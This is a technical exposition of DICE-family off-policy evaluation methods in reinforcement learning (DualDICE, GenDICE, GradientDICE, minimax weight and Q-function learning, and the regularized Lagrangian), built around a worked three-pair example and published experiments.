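The three-pair example shows how the two functions interact. Here f(x) = x²/2, every value starts at zero, exact averages replace batches, and each step has size 1. At first only the starting-state term has a slope, so ν(A, go) rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The residual at (A, go) is now 0.5. The residual at (A, wait) is −0.5 · 0.5 = −0.25, because waiting leads back to A, where the target policy chooses "go". In the second round, ζ moves towards these residuals, reaching 0.2 at (A, go) and −0.1 at (A, wait), while ν(A, go) rises to 1. In the third round, the new values of ζ limit the rise in ν(A, go) to 0.4. They also cause ν(A, wait) to start rising, which will eventually bring the ratio for waiting back to zero. If the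 steps are small enough, ζ settles at the correct values of 1.25, 0 and 2.5.

A true ratio can't be negative, but nothing in the loop prevents ζ from being negative along the way or at the end. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) re-implemented DualDICE and found some negative ratios. Some later DICE methods force ζ to be positive and to average one.

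The code Google Research released for DualDICE adds some practical details. When there are finitely many actions, it averages ν(s′, a′) over all of them, weighted by the target policy's probabilities, instead of sampling a single a′. This removes one source of noise. The code also records the value estimate every 500 steps and returns the mean of the last four recorded values, since the estimate can still fluctuate late in training.

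As a check, the code prints the average of ζ over the batch, which should be close to 1 because the occupancies add up to 1. Passing this check is weak evidence that the ratios are correct, because a ratio of 1 at every pair also passes. In the three-pair example, those ratios give the unweighted average reward of 0.32 instead of the correct 0.5.

The code also weights each transition by γᵗ, where t is its position in the trajectory. This weighting is optional, so the method still fits the behaviour-agnostic setting, which doesn't require t to be known. Any set of positive weights on the log defines a data distribution d^D, and the method works with that distribution as long as the final average uses the same weights. If the log doesn't record the order of transitions, an evaluator can weight them all equally.

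### What the error bound guarantees

For f(x) = x²/2, Nachum and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most of the order of

ε_approx + ε_opt + 1/√N,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of logged transitions. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent, that rewards are bounded, and that the true ratio never exceeds some constant C.

The 1/√N term is the statistical error from having a finite log. It bounds the squared error, so the typical error shrinks only like N^(−1/4). Halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for a plain average of independent rewards. The slower rate comes from the proof method, which bounds the squared error in the ratio by a multiple of the gap between J at the fitted ν and the minimum of J. A log of N transitions determines J only to within about 1/√N. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues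 (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later proved faster rates for estimators of this kind, under additional assumptions about the function classes.

The constants in front of these terms can be large. For example, the part due to random rewards contains the factor C² · ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))² / N. With γ = 0.99, ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))² is about 40,000. It grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, rather than exponentially as in the curse of horizon. C may also be large if the log rarely contains what the target policy does.

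The approximation error ε_approx measures how far the available functions are from the ones that ν and ζ need to represent. A larger network can reduce it, but one component comes from comparing the fitted ζ with residuals computed from the logged next states. In a random environment where no state-action pair occurs twice, those residuals contain the same next-state noise that caused the double-sampling problem. A smooth ζ cannot fit this noise, so this component stays large however long the log is. The estimate may still be accurate, since much of the noise cancels in the final average, but the bound is too loose to show it.

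The optimisation error ε_opt is the gap between the functions that training returns and the exact solution for the same log and function classes. A richer class makes this error larger. With neural networks, the problem is no longer convex, and the alternating steps may circle around a solution or stop at a poor one. In 2019 Nachum and colleagues described the size of this error for neural networks as an open problem. A richer class also increases the constant in the statistical term, because flexible functions can fit more of the noise in a particular log.

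Linear functions avoid the optimisation problem. Suppose that ν and ζ are weighted sums of fixed features ψ(s, a), such as polynomials of the state variables. The objective is then linear in the weights of ν and concave in those of ζ. Nachum and colleagues proved convergence under two main conditions:

- no feature is redundant, meaning that the average of ψ(s, a)ψ(s, a)ᵀ over the log is positive definite;
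- the matrix that links the two sets of weights, the average of (ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′))ψ(s, a)ᵀ, has full rank.

The second condition supplies the curvature that a linear objective lacks. It ensures that any change in the weights of ν creates a slope in ζ, as in the three-pair example. After T steps of stochastic gradient descent with decreasing step sizes, ε_opt is of order 1/T. With SVRG, a variant that periodically computes the gradient on the whole log to cancel the noise of small batches, it falls exponentially. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps in total with the plain method, but only a fixed number of extra steps with SVRG. Both converge to the best solution that the features allow, which may be poor.

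Theory has since covered some neural networks. According to *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization* (2024), earlier convergence proofs dealt with very wide two-layer networks whose internal features stay fixed at their random starting values. The paper's analysis allows the features to change with the data. These results concern idealised networks. In *AVG-DICE*, Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) still list missing convergence guarantees and less stable training among the drawbacks of methods that train two functions against each other.

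A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published DualDICE, raised a different concern about restricted functions. Two environments can produce identical data, as seen through a given set of features, yet have different squared Bellman errors with different minimisers. No amount of data can then show which minimiser is right. The literal objection does not apply to DualDICE's saddle-point objective, which is an average over the samples and so has the same solution in both environments. But if the true ratios differ between the environments, that solution must be wrong in at least one of them. This error is part of the approximation error, and only better features can reduce it.

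### The choice of the convex function

The bound applies to f(x) = x²/2, but a different function worked best in practice. Nachum and colleagues compared penalties of the form f(x) = |x|^p/p for p = 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent moves left, right, up or down and receives more reward the closer it is to one corner. The target policy was the optimal one with a weight of 0.1 on random moves. The behaviour policy put a weight of 0.7 on them, and γ was 0.995. The networks received the agent's coordinates and had to generalise between squares.

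The value p = 1.5 consistently gave the lowest error, often by a wide margin. Nachum and colleagues therefore used it in their neural-network tests on control tasks, so their theorem does not cover the version they tested there. They observed that f strongly affects the stability of optimisation, but offered no theory of why 1.5 works best and left the question to future work.

The three-pair example suggests part of an answer. The choice of p changes the shape of the conjugate f* and the values that ν must reach, though not the ratios:

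| p | f*(ζ) | Curvature of f* at ζ = 2.5 | ν*(B, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | \|ζ\|⁵/5 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| 1.5 | \|ζ\|³/3 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | ζ²/2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | \|ζ\|^(3/2)/(3/2) | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 4 | \|ζ\|^(4/3)/(4/3) | 0.18 | 2.7 |

The curvature determines how strongly each update pulls ζ towards its best value for the current ν. With p = 3 or 4, the pull is weak at large ratios, so these ratios can drift, and so strong near zero that a step of fixed size can overshoot. With a low p, the pull is strong at large ratios, but ν must take extreme values because the residual at the solution is ζ^(1/(p−1)). With p = 1.25, for example, a ratio of 10 requires a residual of 10,000. A network has trouble fitting values that differ so much from one pair to the next. These effects make it plausible that an intermediate p works best, but they do not explain why 1.5 beats 2.

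The evidence for p = 1.5 comes from one small grid, and the ranking may depend on the learning rates. The paper lists 0.001 for ν and 0.0001 for ζ on this task, while the released code defaults to 0.0001 for ν and 0.001 for ζ. Even so, p = 1.5 has become the usual choice. It is the default in the code, and Biswas and colleagues still used it in 2026.

### The experiments of 2019

Nachum and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds and reported the median and quartiles. They compared DualDICE mainly with two methods that use the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The first was a weighted form of per-decision importance sampling. The second learned ratios by temporal differences, updating the estimate at one step from the estimate at a neighbouring step. On the tasks with neural networks, the second method was COP-TD, which updates the next state's ratio from the current state's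 ratio multiplied by π(a|s)/b(a|s).

On Taxi, the grid world from the earlier tests of state ratios, DualDICE only matched the temporal-difference method, with similar errors across different numbers and lengths of trajectories at γ = 0.995. Taxi has few enough states that Nachum and colleagues could minimise J(ν) exactly with matrix operations, so training didn't affect their comparison of the objectives. The experiment tested the duality result but not the training loop, and because it used the state-only version of DualDICE, it didn't test whether the method can do without behaviour probabilities.

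The control tasks tested both. In Cartpole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and its actions are continuous forces. In both, γ was 0.99 and each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Nachum and colleagues varied the behaviour policy from fairly distant to close to the target policy. The table shows the most distant case:

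| | Cartpole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 70% trained policy, 30% random | trained policy plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 |
| Most distant behaviour policy | 55% trained policy, 45% random | trained policy plus noise with standard deviation 0.4 |
| Size of the log | 200 episodes of 250 steps | 1,000 episodes of 40 steps |
| Average reward of the target policy | about 0.8 | about −0.12 |
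| Average reward of that behaviour policy | about 0.1 | about −0.50 |

The policies look similar in the Cartpole column, but their rewards differ greatly because a few more random moves are enough to make the pole fall. An estimator that averaged the logged rewards would be far off.

DualDICE came close to the true value in every case, and its accuracy improved as the behaviour policy approached the target policy. COP-TD began to approach the true value on Cartpole only when the two policies were similar, and its training on Reacher was too unstable for it to learn anything. It did even worse when a network had to estimate the behaviour probabilities from the logged actions.

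These failures reflect known weaknesses of COP-TD as much as strengths of DualDICE. Che and colleagues point out that COP-TD's update has its own double-sampling problem, because it must average over everything that could have led to a given next state, and that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee. On Reacher the action ratios also vary widely. Each action consists of two forces, so when π and b are furthest apart, π(a|s)/b(a|s) ranges from almost zero to (0.4/0.1)² = 16.

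An appendix compares DualDICE with more methods, including doubly robust estimation, simulation with a learned model of the environment, and a Q-function fitted by minimising Bellman errors. In the most distant Reacher case, the Q-function's estimate of the target policy's value was below −0.4, while the true value was about −0.12. On two more control tasks, competing methods again did reasonably well with a few discrete actions (Acrobot) and worse with continuous actions (Pendulum), while DualDICE did well on both, as before.

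These 2019 results come from small simulated tasks. Each log came from a single behaviour policy, so none of the tests included the mixed sources that motivated the method. The behaviour policies were noisier versions of nearly the same policy as the target, so the logs probably contained most of what the target policy does. Nachum and colleagues also searched for good learning rates separately on each control task, and the best rate was about 0.003 on Cartpole and 0.0001 on Reacher. In a simulator, an evaluator can run the target policy to see which rate gives the right answer, but an evaluator who has only a log cannot. Later comparisons have been less favourable to DualDICE. For example, it had a larger error than Biswas and colleagues' own method in all six environments they tested.

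## What changes when future rewards are not discounted?

The tests of DualDICE all discounted future rewards. Some systems, however, run indefinitely, and their operators care about long-run performance. A program that assigns computing jobs to machines, for example, has no natural starting point, and a delay next week matters as much as a delay today. The usual measure is then the average reward per step,

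ρ(π) = limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]/T as T grows.

Setting γ = 1 removes the discounting and gives the average-reward case. The occupancy d^π becomes the long-run share of time that the target policy spends at each state-action pair. In the three-pair example, the policy moves from A to B on its first step and earns 1 on every step after that, so its value is 1 instead of 0.5.

### Why DualDICE fails

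In DualDICE's change of variables, ν is a discounted sum along the target policy's path, and Nachum and colleagues need γ < 1 to keep this sum finite. At γ = 1, a suitable ν may not exist. In the example, "stay" leads from B back to B, so the residual ν − Pν at (B, stay) is zero for every ν. The correct ratio there is 5, because the policy spends all its time at (B, stay), which makes up a fifth of the log, so no ν gives the correct ratio.

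The term that kept ν away from zero also vanishes at γ = 1, because it is multiplied by 1 − γ. Only the average squared residual remains in the objective. Any constant ν minimises it, and the estimated ratio is then zero everywhere.

Setting γ slightly below 1 avoids the breakdown but makes ν hard to fit. In the example, ν*(B, stay) equals 5γ/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.5, 495 at γ = 0.99 and 4,995 at γ = 0.999, although the ratio never exceeds 5. A network would have to represent such large values accurately enough to get the small differences between them right.

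### Where the normalisation constraint comes from

Without discounting, the conservation rule becomes d = Pᵀd. In the example it gives three equations:

- d(A, go) = d(A, wait);
- d(A, wait) = 0;
- d(B, stay) = d(A, go) + d(B, stay).

Both weights at A must be zero, but d(B, stay) can be any number. Every multiple of the ratio (0, 0, 5), including (0, 0, 0), satisfies the equations, so the estimated value could be anything.

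The equations have this defect because they are homogeneous. Every term contains d, so they don't fix its scale. Discounting adds the starting term (1 − γ)μ₀π, which doesn't contain d. Summing the discounted equations over all pairs gives Σd = (1 − γ) + γΣd, so the weights must sum to 1. At γ = 1 this reduces to Σd = Σd, which is true whatever the weights sum to.

The remedy is to add the missing condition E[ζ(s, a)] = 1, where E is the average over the log. Among the multiples of (0, 0, 5), only (0, 0, 5) itself satisfies it, since 0.2 · 5 = 1. This gives the correct estimated value, 0.2 · 5 · 1 = 1. When γ is below 1, the exact solution already satisfies the condition, though later researchers tested whether imposing it still helps.

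Normalisation is enough to determine the solution only if the target policy has a single long-run distribution. Suppose "go" led to B half the time and to another absorbing state, C, the other half. Any division of time between B and C would then satisfy every equation, and nothing in the log would show which division was right.

Nachum and Dai show that the same constraint repairs DualDICE. Adding Σd = 1 to the flow constraints adds one unknown constant c to the dual, which for a quadratic penalty is to minimise

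½ · E[(ν(s, a) − (Pν)(s, a) + c)²] − c

over ν and c. At the solution, the ratio equals the residual plus c. In the example c is 5. It supplies the whole ratio at (B, stay), where the residual must be zero, and residuals of −5 cancel it at the other two pairs.

### GenDICE

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *GenDICE*, worked with the flow equations directly. Take a candidate ζ and let d = ζ · d^D be the reweighted data. Moving d one step forward under the target policy gives

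d⁺ = (1 − γ)μ₀π + γPᵀd.

For the correct ratio, d⁺ and d are the same. GenDICE therefore looks for the ζ ≥ 0 that minimises

D(d⁺‖d) + (λ/2) · (E[ζ(s, a)] − 1)²,

where D is a divergence between the two distributions and the second term penalises weights that do not average to 1. The default is the χ² divergence, D(d⁺‖d) = Σ (d⁺ − d)²/d.

A penalty normally enforces a constraint only approximately, because a small violation can improve the main objective by more than it adds to the penalty. Enforcing the constraint exactly would require λ to grow without limit, which would make the gradients very noisy. Here, however, neither term can be negative and the correct ratio makes both zero, which let Zhang, Dai and colleagues prove that any λ > 0 gives the exact answer.

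The divergence contains d⁺, an average over everything that leads into a pair, inside a nonlinear function. The remedy is the one DualDICE uses for its squared residual. The χ² divergence comes from φ(x) = (x − 1)², whose conjugate is φ*(y) = y + y²/4. Replacing φ with its double conjugate introduces a critic ν, and doing the same for the squared penalty introduces a single number u. The result is

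min over ζ ≥ 0, max over ν and u, of
(1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (γν(s′, a′) − ν(s, a) − ν(s, a)²/4)] + λ · (u · (E[ζ(s, a)] − 1) − u²/2).

One logged transition and two actions from the target policy are again enough for an unbiased gradient, and at γ = 1 the objective no longer depends on the starting states. GenDICE has the same terms linking ζ and ν as DualDICE, apart from the sign, but it penalises ν with ζν²/4, whereas DualDICE penalises ζ with ζ²/2. Zhang, Dai and colleagues keep ζ from going negative by squaring the output of its network.

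Their error bound has the same three parts as DualDICE's, but it limits how far the objective is from its minimum, which limits the error in the ratio only in special cases.

### Tests on web graphs and simulated robots

The method applies to any Markov chain, even one without actions or rewards. PageRank, for example, ranks web pages by how often a random surfer would visit them in the long run. It is normally computed from the whole link structure, but in the offline version the evaluator sees only a sample of the surfer's moves.

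Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested GenDICE on two artificial graphs, with 100 and 500 nodes, and two citation networks, Cora (2,708 nodes) and Citeseer (3,327). The rival method estimated the full matrix of transition probabilities and solved for its long-run distribution. GenDICE was more accurate when data were limited. On the 100-node graph it was still more accurate with 20,000 samples, which is plausible because the matrix has 10,000 entries and the ratio has only 100. Results on this graph changed little for λ between 0.1 and 5. Most divergences performed about equally well, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence was noticeably worse.

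The policy evaluation results are averages over 20 random seeds on Taxi, Cartpole, Reacher and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On Reacher, GenDICE had clearly lower and steadier errors than DualDICE even with discounting, and it remained stable as γ rose from 0.95 to 0.999, while DualDICE became unstable. On Taxi, DualDICE remained competitive at smaller discount factors. Without the normalisation penalty, GenDICE collapsed to the trivial solution, as expected from the algebra.

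Some of the logs in these experiments pooled data from two or three behaviour policies, which the DualDICE paper had not tested. GenDICE remained accurate on these logs. Importance sampling did poorly on the pooled Cartpole data, where it relied on a single policy fitted to data from several. As in the DualDICE tests, though, the pooled policies were all versions of one trained policy with different amounts of noise.

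Zhang, Dai and colleagues describe GenDICE as insensitive to the learning rate, but their results support this only for the easier problems. When the behaviour policy was furthest from the target policy, only the larger learning rates gave reasonable estimates.

### The objection in GradientDICE

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) argued in *GradientDICE* that GenDICE's theory and algorithm are inconsistent. The theory requires ζ ≥ 0. If ζ is negative at some pair, the term −ζν²/4 becomes positive, and the critic can raise the objective without limit by making ν large there. Squaring the output keeps ζ nonnegative, but the objective is then generally no longer convex in the parameters of ζ. Simultaneous descent and ascent may then fail to find the solution, even with a separate parameter for every pair.

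They give an example with one state and two actions that both lead back to it. Each action makes up half of the log, and the target policy chooses each half the time, so both correct ratios are 1. The estimated ratios are written as θ₁² and θ₂². At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, ν = 0 and u = −1, every derivative is zero, so an algorithm that reaches this point stays there and returns ratios of zero.

Another criticism is that the divergence can be negative. Divergences are guaranteed to be non-negative only between distributions with the same total weight, and a candidate ζ may not have the right total. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the objective can then fall below zero, so the correct ratio no longer minimises it. This problem arises only with discounting, because at γ = 1 moving d one step forward preserves its total weight, and the divergence cannot be negative as long as ζ is non-negative. The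 χ² divergence is non-negative for any positive ζ, with or without discounting.

GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a weighted squared difference:

½ · Σ (d⁺ − d)²/d^D + (λ/2) · (E[ζ(s, a)] − 1)².

The denominator is now d^D instead of ζ · d^D. This changes one term in the saddle-point problem, from −E[ζν²/4] to −E[ν²/2]. The objective is therefore linear in ζ and concave in ν whatever the sign of ζ, so the squared output is unnecessary.

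Dropping the constraint ζ ≥ 0 cannot introduce false solutions when γ < 1, because the flow equations have only one solution. For γ = 1, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson use the Perron-Frobenius theorem, which implies that if the target policy can get from every pair to every other, all solutions of d = Pᵀd are multiples of one another. Normalisation then leaves only the correct one.

### What the convergence proof covers

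The proof applies to linear functions. For γ < 1, it assumes the same two conditions as DualDICE's proof, namely that no features are redundant and that the matrix linking the two sets of weights is invertible. Under these conditions, the weights converge with probability one if the step sizes decrease suitably.

At γ = 1 that matrix can easily fail to be invertible, and it is never invertible when a table stores every ratio. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson therefore add a ridge penalty, (ξ/2) times the sum of the squared weights of ζ. The penalty guarantees convergence but pulls the ratios towards zero. In the three-pair example, with a table and λ = 1, the estimated value converges to about 0.96 for ξ = 0.001 and 0.74 for ξ = 0.01, when the correct value is 1. The bias vanishes as ξ approaches zero if the features can represent the true ratio and meet some further conditions, which they could confirm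 only for tables. They left open what happens when the features cannot represent the true ratio. The proof is therefore weakest in the average-reward case, which motivated going beyond DualDICE.

The main GradientDICE experiment used Boyan's Chain, a row of 13 states in which each action moves the agent one or two places towards the end. It covered six values of the discount factor γ from 0.1 to 1, with 30 runs each. After 30,000 steps, GradientDICE had a smaller error in the density ratio than GenDICE on four of the six tasks when the ratio was stored in a table, and on five when it was computed from linear features. Its learning curves were steadier on all of them. DualDICE was the most accurate at γ = 0.1 but became unstable as γ increased.

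### How far the objection reaches

The objection is correct about the algorithm that Zhang, Dai and colleagues ran, but the one-state example exaggerates how damaging it is. If θ₁ is slightly above zero while ν = 0 and u = −1, the derivative with respect to θ₁ is −θ₁, so gradient descent increases θ₁ and moves away from the bad point. Training would get stuck only if it started at exactly zero or landed there by accident. The example shows that GenDICE lacks a guarantee, but it gives little reason to expect this failure.

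GenDICE also has a convex-concave version, given in its appendix, which uses a linear model with nonnegative features and weights. This keeps ζ ≥ 0 without squaring. In the tabular case, the algorithm only has to reset negative entries to zero after each step. With general features the restriction is more limiting, because representing the true ratio may require negative weights. GradientDICE's theoretical advantage is therefore that it allows any linear combination of features.

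GradientDICE largely loses its advantage with neural networks. Its objective is linear in ζ, but ζ is not linear in the network's weights, so the problem is no more convex than GenDICE's and the convergence theorem does not apply. On Reacher, where both methods used networks, their final errors were similar, although GradientDICE's learning curves were again steadier. Removing the squared output may explain the steadier curves, but the evidence comes from one task with quite similar policies (noise of 0.1 in the logged data and 0.05 in the target policy). Zhang, Liu and Whiteson also tuned the learning rates against the true value.

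A different way to handle γ = 1 avoids the ratio altogether. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Average-Reward Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Function Approximation*, estimate the average reward ρ together with a differential value function q, which adds up how far future rewards exceed the average:

q(s, a) = R(s, a) − ρ + (Pq)(s, a).

In the three-pair example, ρ = 1 and q is −1 for "go", −1.7 for "wait" and 0 for "stay". This approach is also behaviour-agnostic, and with linear features two of its three algorithms provably converge. All three beat GradientDICE on a version of Boyan's Chain, and one of them (Diff-GQ1) was consistently the best on simulated robots. Zhang, Wan and colleagues suspect that q is easier to learn because adding any constant to it gives another valid solution, while only one ratio is correct.

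The robot results are weaker evidence against GradientDICE than the chain results, where it performed worse even though the ratio it tries to learn exists. In the robot tasks, the target policy was deterministic, while the behaviour policy added random noise to continuous actions. The log therefore almost never contains the exact action the target policy would take, so there is no finite ratio for GradientDICE to learn.

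## Are these estimators versions of one method?

DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE have different derivations but very similar saddle-point objectives. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) traces this similarity to the pair of linear programs for policy evaluation. According to the paper, the methods differ in the penalties and constraints they add to these programs and in how they estimate the policy's value from the solution.

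### The Lagrangian with rewards

The linear program over occupancies maximises Σ d(s, a)R(s, a) subject to the flow constraints. A Lagrangian moves constraints into the objective by multiplying the violation of each one by a new variable and adding up the products. Here the variable for the constraint at (s, a) is Q(s, a). Writing d as ζ · d^D gives

max over ζ, min over Q of
L(ζ, Q) = (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))].

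The solution is the true ratio ζ* and the target policy's value function Q^π, and L equals ρ(π) there. Unlike Q^π, ν in DualDICE does not depend on the rewards.

The terms of L can be grouped in two ways. As written, L is the value according to Q plus a correction for Q's Bellman residuals. Moving the reward term to the front gives

L(ζ, Q) = E[ζ(s, a) · r] + {(1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))]},

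which is the value according to ζ plus a correction for violated flow constraints. Each grouping leads to an estimator of its own.

### Minimax Weight Learning and Minimax Q-Function Learning

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived both estimators from the Bellman equation without using linear programming. Minimax Weight Learning (MWL) looks for weights ζ that make E[ζ(s, a) · r] equal to ρ(π). On average, r equals Q^π(s, a) − γQ^π(s′, a′), so the error of any ζ is exactly

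ρ(π) − E[ζ(s, a) · r] = (1 − γ) · E[Q^π(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (γQ^π(s′, a′) − Q^π(s, a))].

The evaluator cannot compute the right side because Q^π is unknown. MWL therefore substitutes each function in a chosen class for Q^π and picks the ζ that minimizes the largest absolute result. If the class contains Q^π, this largest result bounds the error of the estimate.

The weights can pass this test without being the true ratio. In the three-pair example, if the class contains only Q^π, a constant weight of 0.5/0.32 = 1.5625 passes and gives the correct value of 0.5, although the true ratios are 1.25, 0 and 2.5. Adding functions to the class rules out other weights until only ζ* is left. A small class allows simple weights with low variance, but the evaluator has to be confident that the class contains Q^π.

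Minimax Q-Function Learning (MQL) swaps the two roles. For any candidate Q,

ρ(π) − (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] = E[ζ*(s, a) · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))].

The right side is the average Bellman residual over the target policy's own experience. MQL replaces ζ* with a class of weighting functions and chooses the Q whose largest weighted residual over that class is smallest. Again, a wrong Q can pass the test. If the class contains only ζ*, then Q = 1 at every pair passes in the example. Its residual is −0.5 for "go" and 0.5 for "stay", and the target policy spends half its time on each, so the average is zero.

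A very rich class causes a different problem. If it contains every weighting function whose mean square is at most 1, the square of the largest weighted residual equals the mean squared Bellman residual, and estimating that requires two next states from the same state-action pair. Uehara, Huang and Jiang therefore interpret the double-sampling problem as the result of using a class too rich for any realistic log to support.

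Both methods become simpler when the class consists of smooth functions defined by a kernel, which measures the similarity of two state-action pairs. The inner maximum then has an exact formula. For MQL, the formula multiplies the Bellman residuals of two independent transitions by the similarity of their state-action pairs, then averages this product over all such pairs of transitions. The evaluator can minimise this average directly without training a critic.

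Linear functions simplify matters further. Suppose that Q and ζ are both weighted sums of the same features ψ(s, a). MWL and MQL then give the same estimate,

(1 − γ) · E[ψ(s₀, a₀)]ᵀ · M⁻¹ · E[ψ(s, a) · r],
where M = E[ψ(s, a)(ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′))ᵀ],

provided that M is invertible. Multiplying the last two factors first gives the weights of Q, while multiplying the first two gives the weights of ζ. The formula is that of LSTDQ, a least-squares method for fitting Q-functions that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. Its usual derivation never mentions occupancy ratios.

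A table with one entry per pair is a special case of linear features. There the estimate also equals the one obtained by estimating the transition probabilities from the log and solving the resulting model. Uehara, Huang and Jiang proved that its variance in large samples is

E[ζ*(s, a)² · (r + γV^π(s′) − Q^π(s, a))²]/n,

where V^π(s′) is the average of Q^π(s′, a′) over the target policy's actions and n is the number of transitions. This is the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in the limit. The state-ratio method with exact behaviour probabilities does not reach it, and on Taxi it was clearly less accurate than MWL.

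### Five switches

The plain Lagrangian is hard to solve by alternating gradient steps because it is linear in Q and in ζ. The simplest example of such a problem is minimising xy over x while maximising it over y, which has its solution at x = y = 0. If x and y are updated simultaneously with step size 0.1, each step increases their distance from the solution by about half a percent, and after a thousand steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. Adding −y²/2 to the objective makes it curved in y, and the same steps then spiral in towards the solution.

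The standard way to add curvature, the augmented Lagrangian method, uses a penalty that is zero at the solution, such as the squared Bellman residual. With logged data, this brings back the double-sampling problem. Yang and colleagues instead put penalties on Q and ζ themselves, which are easy to estimate but can move the solution. Their general objective is

max over ζ, min over Q and c, of
(1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (α_R · r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))] + c · (E[ζ(s, a)] − 1) + α_Q · E[f₁(Q(s, a))] − α_ζ · E[f₂(ζ(s, a))],

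where f₁ and f₂ are convex functions, such as x²/2. It has five switches:

- **Regularising Q** (α_Q > 0) adds curvature in Q and discourages large values.
- **Regularising ζ** (α_ζ > 0) does the same for ζ. It is also equivalent to allowing some slack in the Bellman equation, which should make the solution less sensitive to noisy next states.
- **Including the reward** (α_R = 1 instead of 0) keeps r in the training objective. The final estimate can use the rewards either way.
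- **Positivity** restricts the search to ζ ≥ 0, usually by squaring the network's output.
- **Normalisation** makes ζ average to one. The number c, which also repaired DualDICE at γ = 1, enforces this. Without the switch, c is zero.

The true ratio is already non-negative and averages to one, so with discounting the last two switches are redundant in principle and only narrow the search.

The earlier methods correspond to these settings:

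| Method | Regularises Q | Regularises ζ | Reward | Positivity | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDICE | no | yes | no | no | no |
| GenDICE | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| GradientDICE | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| MWL | no | no | no | no | no |

Switching on the reward in the last row gives the plain Lagrangian, which is the source of MQL's Q. LSTDQ has no row because many settings lead to it. With shared linear features and no positivity or normalisation constraint, every combination of penalty and readout that is unbiased under the theorem below gives the LSTDQ estimate. Differences between the methods therefore come from constraints, richer function classes and the optimiser.

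Setting Q = −ν turns the general objective into exactly DualDICE's saddle-point problem. GenDICE matches less closely, because it multiplies its penalty on the critic by ζ, which the general objective does not, and enforces normalisation through a squared penalty. The correct ratio solves both versions, but training may behave differently. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) asked for a comparison between the original programs and the versions recovered from the Lagrangian, because stable optimisation matters so much, but the published paper does not include one.

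### Three readouts and their bias

Once training has produced Q, ζ and c, there are three ways to compute a value:

- the primal readout, (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] − c, uses the value function;
- the dual readout, E[ζ(s, a) · r], uses the ratio, as DualDICE and GenDICE do;
- the Lagrangian readout, (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E[ζ(s, a) · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))] + c · (E[ζ(s, a)] − 1), uses both.

Yang and colleagues worked out which readouts remain unbiased under regularisation, meaning correct given unlimited data, exact optimisation and functions that can take any form. They considered eight configurations: a penalty on either Q or ζ, with or without the reward, and with or without positivity. Normalisation does not change the result.

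| Regularised function | Reward | Positivity | Primal | Dual | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | yes | no | unbiased | biased | unbiased |
| Q | yes | yes | biased | biased | biased |
| Q | no | yes or no | biased | unbiased | unbiased |
| ζ | yes or no | yes or no | biased | unbiased | unbiased |

The dual readout is unbiased in six of the eight configurations and the primal readout in one. All three readouts are unbiased when there is no penalty and generally biased when both functions are penalised.

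In the three-pair example, a penalty of ζ²/2 on the ratio, with the reward included, biases Q but not the ratio. Minimising over Q still enforces the flow constraints, which only ζ* satisfies, so the penalty cannot change the ratio. The solution is Q = Q^π − ν*, where ν* is DualDICE's function. This Q has values −2.75, −1.075 and −3 at "go", "wait" and "stay", while the true values are 1, 0.8 and 2. The primal readout is then 0.5 · (−2.75) = −1.375, while the dual readout is still 0.5.

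A penalty of Q²/2 with the reward included has the opposite effect. Maximising over an unrestricted ζ enforces the Bellman equation, so Q stays at Q^π and the penalty changes the ratio instead, to 2.65, 0.8 and 9.3. The dual readout rises to 1.956. Requiring ζ ≥ 0 can also bias the primal readout, because it weakens the Bellman equation to an inequality. Q may then lie above Q^π, which can reduce the penalty when values are negative.

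Without the reward, as in GradientDICE, the same penalty on Q gives the solution Q = 0. The penalty then does not conflict with the constraints, so the ratio is correct, but Q contains no information about the policy's value.

### Double robustness

The Lagrangian readout is unbiased in seven of the eight configurations because it needs only one of its two functions to be right. Statisticians call this property double robustness. Without normalisation, a result of Uehara, Huang and Jiang implies that the error of the readout is

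E[(ζ(s, a) − ζ*(s, a)) · (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))].

This is the average product of the error in the ratio and the Bellman residual of Q. If the ratio is right, the first factor is zero everywhere. If Q is right, the second factor averages to zero at every pair. The three-pair example confirms this:

| Q | ζ | Lagrangian readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | true ratio | 0.5 |
| Q^π | 1 everywhere | 0.5 |
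| 0 everywhere | 1 everywhere | 0.32 |

In the last row both functions are wrong, and the readout is simply the average reward in the log.

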